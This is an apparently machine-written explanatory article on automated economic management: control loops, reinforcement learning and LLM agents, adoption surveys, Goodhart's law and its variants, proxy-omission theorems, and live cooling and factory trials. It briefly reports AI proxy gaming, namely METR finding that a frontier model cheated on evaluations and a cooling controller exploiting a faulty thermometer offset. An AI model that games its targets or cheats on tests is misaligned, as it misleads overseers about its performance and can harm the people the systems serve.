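# Effects of automated economic management on the health of economic and industrial systems

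## What is automated economic management, and what counts as a healthy system?

Automated economic management is the use of software to make or carry out decisions about production, stock, prices, trades, staffing or the allocation of resources, while people set the software's goals and limits. The term covers old and simple equipment as well as recent artificial intelligence (AI). In a chemical plant, a controller opens and closes a steam valve to hold a reactor at 180 °C. A supermarket's ordering system counts the milk sold today and sends the dairy an order for tomorrow. A hotel's pricing program raises the rate for a Saturday night as the rooms fill. A pension fund selling a million shares can use a trading program that splits the sale into thousands of small orders to avoid pushing the price down. A café chain's scheduling tool forecasts customers by the hour and fills the rota to match.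 In trials, AI models have run entire small businesses, choosing the goods and setting the prices.

### The control loop

Nearly all of these programs use a control loop. The software measures a quantity, compares it with a goal, acts to close the gap, and measures again. Suppose a shop's target is 60 cartons of milk, counting both those on the shelf and those on their way. If there are 22 on the shelf and 15 in a lorry, the program orders 60 − (22 + 15) = 23, then counts again the next day. Operations researchers call this a base-stock policy.

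The steam valve needs something a little more elaborate, usually a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes PID control as a reaction to current, accumulated and changing errors. If *e* is the gap between the desired and the measured temperature, the controller sets the valve by

*u*(*t*) = *K*ₚ *e*(*t*) + *K*ᵢ ∫ *e* d*t* + *K*_d d*e*/d*t*.

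The *K*ₚ term increases the correction as the gap grows. The integral removes a small error that has persisted for hours, and the derivative eases the valve back when the gap is already closing fast. An engineer picks the three constants. In model predictive control, the software uses an explicit model of the plant to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, then plans again from the new measurements.

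The goal in such a loop has to be something the software can measure, and that quantity is a proxy for what the owners or society want. Facebook's Horizon platform, which among other things chose whether to send a notification to a user's phone, is a well-documented example. According to Rawat, Horizon logged a list of business metrics *M* after each decision and combined them into a single score, *R* = *w*ᵀ*M*, using weights *w* that staff supplied. For notifications, the metrics included the user's interactions and activity, along with a penalty for sending. With made-up weights of 1 for an interaction and −0.2 for a send, a notification that draws one interaction scores 0.8 and one that the user ignores scores −0.2. Other weights would have trained the same software, on the same logs, to behave differently. Anything about the user that *M* leaves out effectively has a weight of zero.

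### Controllers that learn

Engineers write the rule of a PID controller themselves, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error. The software observes the state of the system, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its rule to collect more reward over time. It usually maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ*R*ₜ, a sum of future rewards in which γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An RL controller can therefore accept a loss today for a gain next month, provided that the reward includes the gain. Much of the training happens in simulators, where mistakes do no harm. Rawat finds that field applications outside games, robotics and the training of language models are rare and that few are adequately documented. Those that exist generally restrict the controller to a narrow set of actions and have guardrails, which are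 fixed limits on what it may do, even when another action would score better on its proxy.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, and an LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a written description of the situation and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool to use and instructions for using it, such as an order for 40 cans of lemonade from a certain wholesaler. The program places the order, adds the result to the description, and starts the cycle again. People can state the goal in ordinary words, such as "run the shop at a profit". This makes an agent far more versatile than a valve controller, but it also leaves much unspecified, such as how much customer goodwill is worth losing for a given profit.

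### Degrees of autonomy

The same ordering software can have very different amounts of power. It may only propose orders for a buyer to approve. It may place orders of up to, for example, £5,000 by itself and pass larger ones to a person. Or it may act without approval, in which case people learn of its decisions from the logs and the results. The official arrangement can overstate how much control people have. A buyer who approves 400 proposals a day has, in practice, little more control than if the software placed the orders without approval.

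Finance has some of the few figures on this. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Firms said 55% of their AI use cases involved some degree of automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the software could make a range of decisions but people were meant to oversee the critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of use cases were fully autonomous. But a count of use cases gives a trivial tool the same weight as a lending model, and the firms rated 62% of use cases as low materiality. The figures are also nearly two years old.

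Official statistics for the wider economy mostly count the use of AI, not automated economic management. According to Tran's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the U.S. Census Bureau's series shows that 22% of American businesses used AI at the end of July 2026, up 4 percentage points since the beginning of the year. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer.

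Much of the jump in reported AI use between September and November 2025 comes from a change in the Bureau's question. The Bureau used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services" and since November has asked about AI in any business function. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, puts the rate at 10% in September on the old question and 17.3% in November on the new one.

A firm can report that it uses AI because someone in the office drafts letters with a chatbot. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that American firms using AI most often applied it to sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). The least common uses were in production, distribution and sourcing, the functions that include plant control and stock ordering. Two-thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help with tasks that workers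 already did. Only about 10% of the businesses that the Bureau approached responded, so they may not be typical.

European figures also cover a broad range of technologies. The share of EU businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, and the most common use was text mining, the analysis of written content, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The EU survey counts a firm as a user if it uses any one of seven technologies, including text mining, speech recognition, autonomous vehicles and workflow automation (the list is reproduced in Statistics Netherlands' *AI technologies*, 2025).

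AI surveys also miss some automated management, since a PID controller or a plain reorder rule contains no AI. Surveys of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, schedule, monitor or evaluate workers, find much higher rates of use, partly because they count software without AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, asked over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms had at least one such tool. The share who said yes was 90% in the United States, an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. But the OECD's definition includes tools that only collect data about workers.

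Estimates from other European surveys range from 14.5% of firms to 51.3% of workers (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). Most current applications assist managers without fully automating their decisions. None of these surveys measures how many decisions firms have handed over to automated systems.

### What counts as health

A factory, market or economy is healthy if it can keep serving its purpose for years. This definition is too vague to test, so it helps to break it into measurable parts.

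| Part of system health | Possible measures |
|---|---|
| Average output | Units per week, cost per unit, share of orders that arrive on time |
| Worst-case losses | The worst month in ten years, or the average loss over the worst 1% of days |
| Recovery time | Days from a breakdown until output is back at its usual level |
| Buffers | Days of stock in hand, idle capacity, months of cash |
| Equipment and skills | Overdue maintenance, failure rates, number of staff who can run the line by hand |
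| Competition | Number of independent sellers, gap between price and cost, ease of switching |
| Ability to change course | Time and cost of replacing a supplier, a product or the software itself |

Managers can measure average output every week, but worst-case losses may take a decade to appear, and the loss of a skill may go unnoticed until somebody needs it. This difference matters for automated control because software improves what it can frequently measure.

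In an invented example, the owner of a bottling line stops it four times a year for a two-day overhaul. With this upkeep, the line has a 2% chance each year of a serious breakdown, which would stop it for 40 days. It loses an average of 4 × 2 + 0.02 × 40 = 8.8 days a year. The owner then installs scheduling software set to maximize output, and the software cuts the overhauls to one a year. The chance of a breakdown rises to 10%, but the average loss falls to 2 + 0.10 × 40 = 6 days, so the line produces more in an average year. However, it is also five times as likely to stop for 40 days, and the owner could then lose a large customer or, if cash is short, the business.

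Suppose instead that the chance of a breakdown had risen to 20%. The average loss would be 2 + 0.20 × 40 = 10 days, and the new schedule would be worse even on average. Yet a three-year trial would have a 0.8³ ≈ 51% chance of passing without a breakdown. In that case, the owner would see six extra days of production every year and would probably extend the scheme to the other lines.

### Three questions, and the right comparison

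Arguments about automation often conflate three questions: whether the controller meets its target, whether meeting that target benefits the firm, and whether the firm's gain benefits the wider system.

A parcel company might give its routing software the target of increasing deliveries per driver-hour, and the figure might rise from 20 to 24. The software has met its target, but whether the company is better off depends on what else happened. If drivers now throw parcels over fences and quit after three months, the cost of refunds and recruitment may cancel out the saving. Even if profit rises, some of it may come from vans that block cycle lanes at rush hour. This harms people who had no part in the decision, which economists call an externality. Other people can also gain when a company loses, as when a price cut reduces one seller's profit but is very good for buyers.

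Each question needs its own evidence. The software's logs are enough to show whether it hit the target, but judging its effect on the firm takes several years of accounts. Judging its effect on the wider system takes data on rivals, customers, workers and neighbours, which the firm often does not have. Rawat contrasts economists, who focus on working out what the objective is, with control engineers, who typically take the objective as given and ask whether they can compute and deploy a good policy. Engineering results are therefore good evidence that a controller can hit a target, but weaker evidence of how it affects the firm or the wider system.

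Adding up the results for individual firms also doesn't give the answer for the whole system. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, reviews how systems of many interacting parts develop properties that none of the parts has, and he includes economic instability among such problems. For example, one van that leaves a jammed road for a side street saves ten minutes, but if every van in the city uses the same routing software, the jam moves to the side street.

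All three questions also need a comparison, and the choice of comparison can change the answer. Rawat simulated a two-stage supply chain with average customer demand of five units per period, and ran several ordering methods 20 times each for 500 periods. By the end, the best learning method cost 8.00 per period, against 6.61 for the optimal policy. A naive rule that ordered the average of past demand cost about 106, roughly thirteen times as much as the learning method. A simple base-stock rule at each stage cost 9.84, so the learning method was only about a fifth cheaper, a gap of roughly two standard errors. Over the whole run, the base-stock rule cost less, because the learning method's early mistakes were expensive. Rawat had also given this learning method the base-stock form in advance. A standard deep RL method without that help ended at about 211 per period, worse than the naive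 rule.

No person placed orders in that simulation, but in most of the decisions considered here, software replaces a person, often one who already uses an older program. Automated management should therefore be compared with human management as it is, not with perfection. Human managers also work to targets, such as quarterly sales, labour cost as a share of revenue, and output per shift. They are just as subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its link to the goal once people use it as a target. A plant manager whose bonus depends on this year's output has the same reason to skip an overhaul as the software on the bottling line. Some managers will order the overhaul anyway when they hear a bearing squeal, while others will leave it for their successor.

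## Why does pushing on a target separate it from the purpose behind it?

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who joined the Bank of England in 1968. At the time, the Bank restrained lending largely through direct controls on banks, and some of its officials wanted to rely on interest rates instead. Interest rates would work only if the public's demand for money responded predictably to interest rates and incomes. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that he and his colleagues estimated this relationship from past data and found it quite stable. The Bank used this result as one argument for lifting the controls in 1971.

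Within a couple of years, the equation had failed. Bank lending and broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied. Goodhart attributes much of this to the reform itself, which freed banks to compete. At times they offered such high rates on large deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing and redepositing the money. These loans raised the measured money supply without financing any spending. Narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, stayed close to the old pattern.

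Goodhart noticed that similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and that they almost always failed worst for the measure the central bank had chosen to watch. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (as worded in Goodhart, 2006). By his own account, reproduced in the blog post *Goodhart's law* (2018), he meant this as a humorous aside based on limited observation. The episode is not a clean test of the law, because an oil shock and a property boom hit in the same years, and critics blamed lax policy. Broad money also surged before inflation did, so many British economists concluded that it was the right measure after all.

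### The Lucas critique

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), gave a theoretical reason to expect such failures. Economists were using models of the form

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ),

where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is policy, *ε* is random shocks and *θ* is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To judge a new policy, they put it in as *x* and kept *θ* fixed. But *θ* summarises how people make decisions, and people decide partly on the basis of the policy they expect. If the policy changes, *θ* changes too.

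Lucas's clearest example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The usual method treated any credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to end soon has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas assumed a 14% cost of capital, 15% yearly depreciation, and a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one. Under these assumptions, switching the credit on raises the amount of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the usual method predicts, though he thought a more realistic model would give a somewhat smaller ratio. A broken relationship isn't always bad news, since the policy here is stronger than forecast, but it does make the old data a poor guide to the new policy.

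Lucas also argued that a model can be good at short-term forecasts and useless for choosing a policy. This matters for any controller that learns from logs. Suppose a shop's pricing software learns from a few surprise discounts that each one sharply increases sales. If the software then discounts every Friday, customers will learn to wait for Friday, and its estimate will be wrong, even though it fitted the past data perfectly.

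### Four ways to lose the link

Both arguments involve people responding to a policy, but a target can also separate from its purpose when nobody responds. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In the regressional kind, selecting the highest score also selects for errors that inflate the score. In the extremal kind, pressure on the measure pushes the system into conditions where the measure's old relationship with the goal doesn't hold. In the causal kind, the action that raises the measure breaks its link with the goal. In the adversarial kind, other people exploit the measure for their own aims. Several of these often happen at once.

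### Regressional: the luckiest score

Suppose a retailer's software tests many promotions for a week each and keeps the one with the highest score. The score is the promotion's lasting value plus noise, such as a spell of warm weather. Let both be independent and normally distributed around zero with a variance of 1. The expected value of a promotion that scores *m* is then

E[value | score = *m*] = *m* × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise)) = *m*/2.

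A promotion that scores +3 is worth +1.5 on average, because value and noise vary equally and so each accounts for half of the score. If the software tests 10 promotions, the winner scores about 2.2 on average and is worth 1.1. If it tests 1,000, the winner scores about 4.6 and is worth 2.3. Testing more promotions has doubled both the winner's value and the amount by which its score overstates that value. This kind of divergence, which Manheim and Garrabrant regard as unavoidable with any inexact measure, is fairly harmless by itself.

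The retailer can correct its forecast by halving every score, but this doesn't change which promotion wins. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that such a correction does not necessarily lead to a better choice, because it adds no new information about the options. However, correcting the scores can help a great deal when the noise has a known pattern. Suppose the error is always either +10 or −10, while true values rarely stray more than a few points from zero. A promotion that scores 9 is then almost certainly worth −1, and one that scores −8 is almost certainly worth 2, so picking the higher score would be a mistake.

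The result that more testing brings more value depends on the noise being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses cases where very large errors are more common. In one case, the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the noise follows a power law, with the chance of an error larger than *x* proportional to *x*^−2.5.

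A good promotion, worth 1, needs noise above *m* − 1 to score above *m*, while a worthless one, worth 0, needs noise above *m*. This makes the good promotion (*m*/(*m* − 1))^2.5 times as likely to score above *m*. The ratio is 5.7 for a score of 2, 1.3 for a score of 10, and only 1.03 for a score of 100, so good and worthless promotions are almost equally common among the very highest scorers. As the software becomes more selective, the average value of its picks rises at first, then falls sharply back to 0.5, the same as choosing at random.

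El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law because, among the top scorers, higher scores tend to come with lower value. In the weak version, which occurs with exponential noise, further selection neither helps nor harms. They also construct a case in which the expected value falls without limit. That case requires the worst options to have the most extreme errors, as might happen if the worst suppliers were the most likely to falsify their figures.

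They derive a rough limit on how selective one should be when errors have heavy tails. If the score and the value have a correlation of *ρ*, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/*ρ*² − 1). For a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about half the options. For 0.99, it's 14%, and picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. When errors are normally distributed, their formula allows much stricter selection. At a correlation of 0.99, the score remains a useful guide down to roughly the best option in 50 billion.

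However, the rule is far too strict in some cases, because harm can set in much later when value is also heavy-tailed. In one of their calculations, harm appeared when selecting about one option in four million, while the rule would have put the limit at one in 256. If value has a heavier tail than the error, the score becomes a better guide as selection tightens. This may be true of some product launches, where a few hits earn most of the money.

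Most of these theorems assume that the error is independent of the true value, which is often unrealistic. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the error have light tails. They also give an example with a heavy-tailed error in which over-optimisation occurs. None of this work measures the errors in a real firm's proxies, so managers can use it to decide what to check but not to predict what they will find.

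### Extremal: beyond the old data

The managers of a repair depot may want to keep its staff busy. In the simplest model of a queue, if staff are busy for a share *u* of the time, the average job waits *u*/(1 − *u*) times as long as an average repair takes. The wait is 1 repair time when staff are busy 50% of the time, and 2.3 repair times at 70%. Software that fits a straight line through these two points would predict a wait of 4 repair times at 95%, but the formula gives 19.

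The relationship between workload and waiting is the same throughout, but the software has learned a simplified version that works only near the old data. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from a change of regime, in which the relationship itself changes beyond some boundary. A warehouse can save electricity by letting its cold store warm from 2 °C to 4 °C with little harm to the meat, but the meat soon spoils if the store warms a few degrees more. *Embedded Agency* notes that gentle optimisation may never reveal the problem, because it never takes the system far enough. A successful trial at moderate settings is therefore weak evidence about how the system will behave at extreme ones.

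### Causal and adversarial: broken links and gaming

A lender may find that borrowers who check their accounts every week rarely default. Its software then sends reminders, and more borrowers check their accounts. If borrowers check their accounts and repay their loans because they are careful, the reminders won't change the number of defaults. Checking will also become a worse predictor of repayment, even though no one has cheated, because a careless borrower who responds to reminders now looks the same as a careful one. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a map of wind speeds to place windmills and forgets that many windmills will slow the wind.

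Pushing on a target can separate it from its purpose when people respond in ways that serve their own aims. Suppose an online marketplace ranks sellers by customer ratings. Ratings reflect the quality of the goods, but also other things, including the seller's willingness to buy fake reviews. Before the ranking mattered, few sellers had reason to pay for reviews. Afterwards, the sellers at the top may be those who cheat most, and a marketplace that relies more heavily on ratings will attract more cheating. The borrowers who redeposited their loans in 1973 distorted the Bank of England's figures in much the same way, though they were only after a profit, and Soviet factories gamed their output targets for decades.

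### The plant that skips its upkeep

An accurate measure can also do damage because of what it leaves out. A hypothetical plant, for example, has 100 working hours a week. If it spends 10 of them on upkeep, it makes 90 units every week. If it spends none, it makes 100 units in the first week, but its output then falls by 2% a week as the machines wear.

| Week | Output with upkeep | Output without upkeep | Running total: gain or loss from skipping upkeep |
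|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100.0 | +10 |
| 6 | 90 | 90.4 | +31 |
| 7 | 90 | 88.6 | +29 |
| 11 | 90 | 81.7 | +6 |
| 12 | 90 | 80.1 | −4 |
| 52 | 90 | 35.7 | −1,429 |

A plant that skips upkeep makes more each week through week 6 than it would with upkeep, and its running total stays ahead until week 12. An eight-week trial would show a gain of 3.6%, but after a year the plant would have made 31% less.

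Unlike the bottling line, which risked a rare breakdown, this plant declines steadily and visibly. The trouble comes from how far ahead the controller counts output. An RL controller making a permanent choice between the two plans might maximise Σ γᵗ*R*ₜ, where *R* is weekly output. It would skip upkeep if γ were below about 0.85 per week and keep it if γ were higher. Upkeep does not need its own term in the reward, because a high enough γ gives sufficient weight to the later output that upkeep protects.

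### Goals that the proxy leaves out

Economists studied this problem in employment long before they applied it to software. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. They assume that the worker dislikes risk and finds effort costly, that the measurements contain normal noise, and that pay rises in a straight line with the measured results. Suppose the employer can measure output but not upkeep. The best bonus per unit of output is then

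*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on output and on upkeep, respectively, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, and *σ*² is the noise in measured output. The *C* terms describe how quickly effort becomes more burdensome, and *C*₁₂ is positive when work on one task makes the other more tiring.

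In the top line, *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of upkeep the worker gives up for each extra unit of effort on output. If an extra hour on output displaces half an hour of upkeep, and an hour of upkeep is worth twice as much as an hour on output, the top line is zero and the employer should pay no bonus. This holds even if the employer can measure output perfectly. In an extreme version, the worker cares only about total effort and will do some work without a bonus, and output is worthless to the firm without some upkeep. Any bonus for output then draws all the effort away from upkeep, so a flat wage is best.

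Only part of this carries over to software. A controller doesn't tire or worry about risk, but its machine hours and money are limited, so one task can still displace another. The flat wage doesn't carry over, because it works only if the worker is somewhat willing to do the job anyway. If a controller gets the same reward whatever it does, the reward gives it no incentive to run the plant well rather than leave it idle.

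Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a related theorem about software. They describe the world by a list of attributes, such as output, safety and the condition of the machines. People want more of each attribute, but all draw on limited resources, and each has a minimum possible level. The software is given a proxy, a target that includes only some of the attributes, and keeps raising it for as long as it can. If the process settles, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its minimum.

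The main step in the proof is that whenever an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the software can get a higher score by lowering it and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts. The score is therefore highest only when every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Whether people end up worse off depends on how much they value what they lose compared with what they gain.

Suppose a plant divides 100 units of resources between output *a* and machine condition *b*, with *b* at least 1, and people's welfare is ln *a* + ln *b*. At *a* = 20 and *b* = 80, welfare is 7.38. Software that counts only output will shift resources towards *a*. Welfare will rise to 7.82 at an even split, and an owner who checked then would be pleased with the results. As the shift continues, welfare will fall back to 7.38 at *a* = 80 and *b* = 20, then to 4.60 at *a* = 99 and *b* = 1.

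The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes the software can reach any combination the resources allow and keep optimising indefinitely, whereas real controllers mostly have a narrow set of actions. It also assumes that all the goals compete for the same resources. Many do, but some help each other, as when a clean workshop both prevents accidents and speeds up production.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

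Automated management often acts on predictions, and those actions can change the outcomes being predicted. *Performative Prediction*, by Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020), describes this mathematically. Data in ordinary machine learning come from a fixed distribution, but in the paper's framework the distribution depends on the model in use. Introducing a new model therefore changes the data, and the old accuracy figures no longer apply. The idea is close to Lucas's, with the prediction model in place of government policy.

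Suppose a lender charges more to borrowers with a higher predicted risk of default, and the extra cost pushes some of them into default. Let the actual default rate be 4% plus half the predicted rate. If the lender predicts 4%, it will see 6%. If it retrains its model and predicts 6%, it will see 7%, and with further retraining both rates approach 8%. At 8% the forecast is exactly right, so a lender that checked only the model's accuracy would not notice that half of the defaults are due to the prices based on it.

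Perdomo and colleagues call such a resting point performatively stable, and note that it may differ from the best achievable result. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the loss function is sufficiently well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. In the lending example, the default rate has to change by less than one percentage point for each one-point change in the prediction. If the default rate were 4% plus 1.2 times the prediction, successive rounds of retraining would give 8.8%, 14.6% and 21.5%, and the rate would keep rising until the formula no longer applied.

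El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a similar problem in content recommendation. In their model, a user's tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen, and the designers' test underestimates this drift. They tried 100,000 settings of the algorithm and found a strong correlation, 0.8, between the test score and the user's true satisfaction. But the setting with the best test score achieved a true satisfaction of only 986, against 56,539 for the best setting. They don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows how a test on fixed data can miss a problem that appears only once the software is in use.

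### How much pressure is too much?

These dangers may well be smaller than they sound. In nearly all the examples above, some optimisation helps. The retailer that picks the best of 1,000 promotions does better than one that picks at random, and the plant that starts with too little output gains from a controller that raises it. For a reactor that has to stay at 180 °C, the proxy is so close to the immediate purpose that the two can hardly diverge.

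Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that letting a person update the proxy while the software runs can lead to better results than leaving it fixed. But a target can also separate from its purpose when people are in charge. Goodhart observed that authorities who set a target may change their own behaviour, or ignore manipulation by others, so that they can claim success.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are much less optimistic. They argue that nobody can tell in advance at what point more optimisation becomes harmful, and that for general-purpose AI the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default. They add that a trained system won't exactly maximise even the objective its designers wrote down, because data, computing power and model size are all limited.

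They are right that the breaking point is hard to predict, since it depends on the rarest and largest errors, which a firm has seen least. Their claim about the default is harder to accept for ordinary business software, because it rests on argument rather than a count of real systems, and the same mathematics includes cases where optimisation stays useful. A firm that measures its actual purpose from time to time can also find the breaking point after crossing it. That is soon enough to correct a badly chosen promotion, but too late to save a machine from ruin. Limiting how far the software optimises is one possible remedy.

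### What automation changes

Speed matters because software can make far more decisions than a manager between reviews. If a company reviews results every quarter, a manager who changes prices once a month makes three changes before each review, while software that changes them hourly makes over 2,000.

Software can also search much more widely. In the promotion example with normal noise, going from 10 options to a million raises the winner's expected value from 1.1 to 3.4, which is a real benefit. With heavy-tailed noise and limited value, the same search would lose most of the benefit. A wide search is more likely to find loopholes that no designer thought of. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in June 2026 that its estimate of a frontier model's ability depended on how it scored the model's cheating.

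In a trial at a single site, it is easy to overlook the effect of running the same program everywhere. If 500 shop managers each misjudge demand by an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, most of the mistakes cancel out, and their average error has a standard deviation of about 0.04. If one program makes the same error in every shop, nothing cancels and the standard deviation stays at 1. Every shop then has the same problem until someone notices it, though the chain can correct the program in all 500 shops at once, which is much easier than changing 500 managers' habits.

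The last difference is that a person has an unwritten sense of what the job is for. A manager told to cut stock knows without being told that the shop shouldn't run out of baby milk. A conventional controller gives this no weight unless someone includes it in the reward or sets a guardrail. LLM agents may do somewhat better, because their training text contains a great deal about what shopkeepers and customers want, but they may not always act on that knowledge.

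## Does automated control make factories, buildings and power grids run better?

Physical plants suit automated control well because sensors can measure much of what an owner cares about, such as the temperature of a room and the electricity it takes to cool it. Most plants had automatic controllers long before anyone added AI, so the best recent evidence compares newer automation with older automation. It doesn't show how either compares with manual control.

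### Cooling two buildings

The most convincing results come from live trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems. In these trials, an RL controller ran the cooling plants at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It used about 9% less energy than the existing controller at one site and 13% less at the other (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*).

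Such a plant chills water, pumps it through the building and releases the heat outdoors through cooling towers. The existing controller followed hand-written rules about which machines to run and what temperatures to aim for. The RL controller chose 12 such settings every five minutes, using 50 sensor readings. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. Comfort and safety were handled through 59 limits on the settings and 24 on readings that the settings affect, such as water temperature.

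Software can check a setting before using it, but it has to predict a reading. Ten neural networks, trained on the plant's own data, each predicted the energy use and the limited readings over the next 15 minutes. If *μ* is the average of the ten predictions for a reading, *σ* their spread and *u* the upper limit, the controller discarded any action for which

*μ* + *σ* > *u*.

For example, if the networks predicted a peak water temperature of 44.5 °F with a spread of 0.8 °F, the controller would reject the action under a 45 °F limit. It started with up to 100,000 candidate actions and usually picked the one that met the limits with the lowest total of predicted energy use and a penalty for disagreement among the networks' predictions. About 5% of the time, it tried a promising but uncertain action to learn from it.

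The existing controller took over if no action remained or if a reading broke its limit by more than a set tolerance. Either company could also switch the RL controller off at any time.

The two controllers ran the plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. The RL controller kept to the limits about as well as the old one. Engineers had tuned the old controller before the trial, so the savings over a typical plant might be larger. However, the companies were testing their own product, and the trials ran between the cool and warm seasons. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines had little room for adjustment.

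Three months is also too short to show much about wear. A controller that looks 15 minutes ahead and counts only energy does not take wear into account. The engineers therefore barred it from switching chillers on and off more than once every two hours, and used a hand-written rule to set how many chillers to run.

Writing such limits took a lot of work. The building managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to list every one in advance. Some combinations of limits left the controller with no permitted action, and others ruled out actions the old controller took routinely.

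Because the old controller followed fixed rules, many settings hardly ever changed in its records, and the networks learned to predict energy use without using the settings. Their forecasts looked accurate but were useless for choosing an action, which is the problem Lucas described in economic policy. The engineers eventually trained the networks only on data from the RL controller's own decisions, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

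The controller also learned to work around faulty thermometers inside the chillers, which read 2 °F higher than the main thermometer on the shared pipe. The limit at the main thermometer was 45 °F, and the controller could set the chillers to 47 °F and still meet it. This saved energy, but the readings would have been identical if the main thermometer had been the faulty one, and the building would then have received water that was too warm.

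The trials built on earlier work in Google's data centres. In 2016, DeepMind announced that its software, which then only made recommendations, had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. In 2018, it reported average savings of about 30% from a version that controlled the cooling directly. Both figures are a company's claims about its own buildings, published in blog posts with far less detail than the reports on the later trials. Demand for cooling also tends to be steadier in a data centre than in a shopping centre.

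### From simulation to a real factory

Published results from factories are scarce. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, found very few studies in which reinforcement learning ran a real industrial energy system. Both of the studies they describe took place at one research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany. A 2026 study of cooling in the chemical and pharmaceutical industry was done only in simulation.

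The Darmstadt factory's heating network has a gas boiler, a heat store and two units that burn gas to make heat and electricity. The controller decides when to run the boiler and each unit, and when to charge or empty the store. It has to keep the supply at 70 °C during production and 55 °C otherwise, while electricity prices change through the day. Researchers trained a reinforcement learning controller in a simulator, then tested it against the factory's existing control rules.

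| Measure | Simulation, existing rules | Simulation, RL | Factory, existing rules | Factory, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run of the heat-and-power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

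Over 90 simulated days, reinforcement learning cut the cost by 18% and did better on every measure except the length of the units' runs. Over three days in the real factory, it cost about 4% more than the existing rules and fell much further short of the target temperature, though its emissions were slightly lower.

One cause is that the simulator was inaccurate, even though the researchers had calibrated it with data from the factory. In a two-day check, its totals were off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Several of its fitted constants were also at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests an error in the model or the measurements. RL makes such errors more harmful because it tends to pick actions that the simulator overrates.

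The controller also lacked information. Hot water settles in layers, so three thermometers in a tank can't show exactly how much heat it holds. The controller also had no forecasts of demand or prices. In both simulation and the factory, it left one heat-and-power unit idle and kept switching the store between charging and discharging. This kept the system stable but did little to exploit cheap electricity. Lademann and colleagues blame the missing forecasts, the weights in the reward and a discount factor that gave too little weight to later savings.

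Unlike in the Trane trials, the reward accounted for wear. It counted maintenance as a cost and included penalties for switching machines on and for running a heat-and-power unit for less than three hours, the manufacturer's minimum average. A guardrail also prevented the controller from ending a run before three hours. In simulation, runs averaged 4.4 hours, which met the minimum but meant about 3.5 times as many starts per running hour as under the existing rules. The reward's weights gave the controller little incentive to run units for much longer than the minimum.

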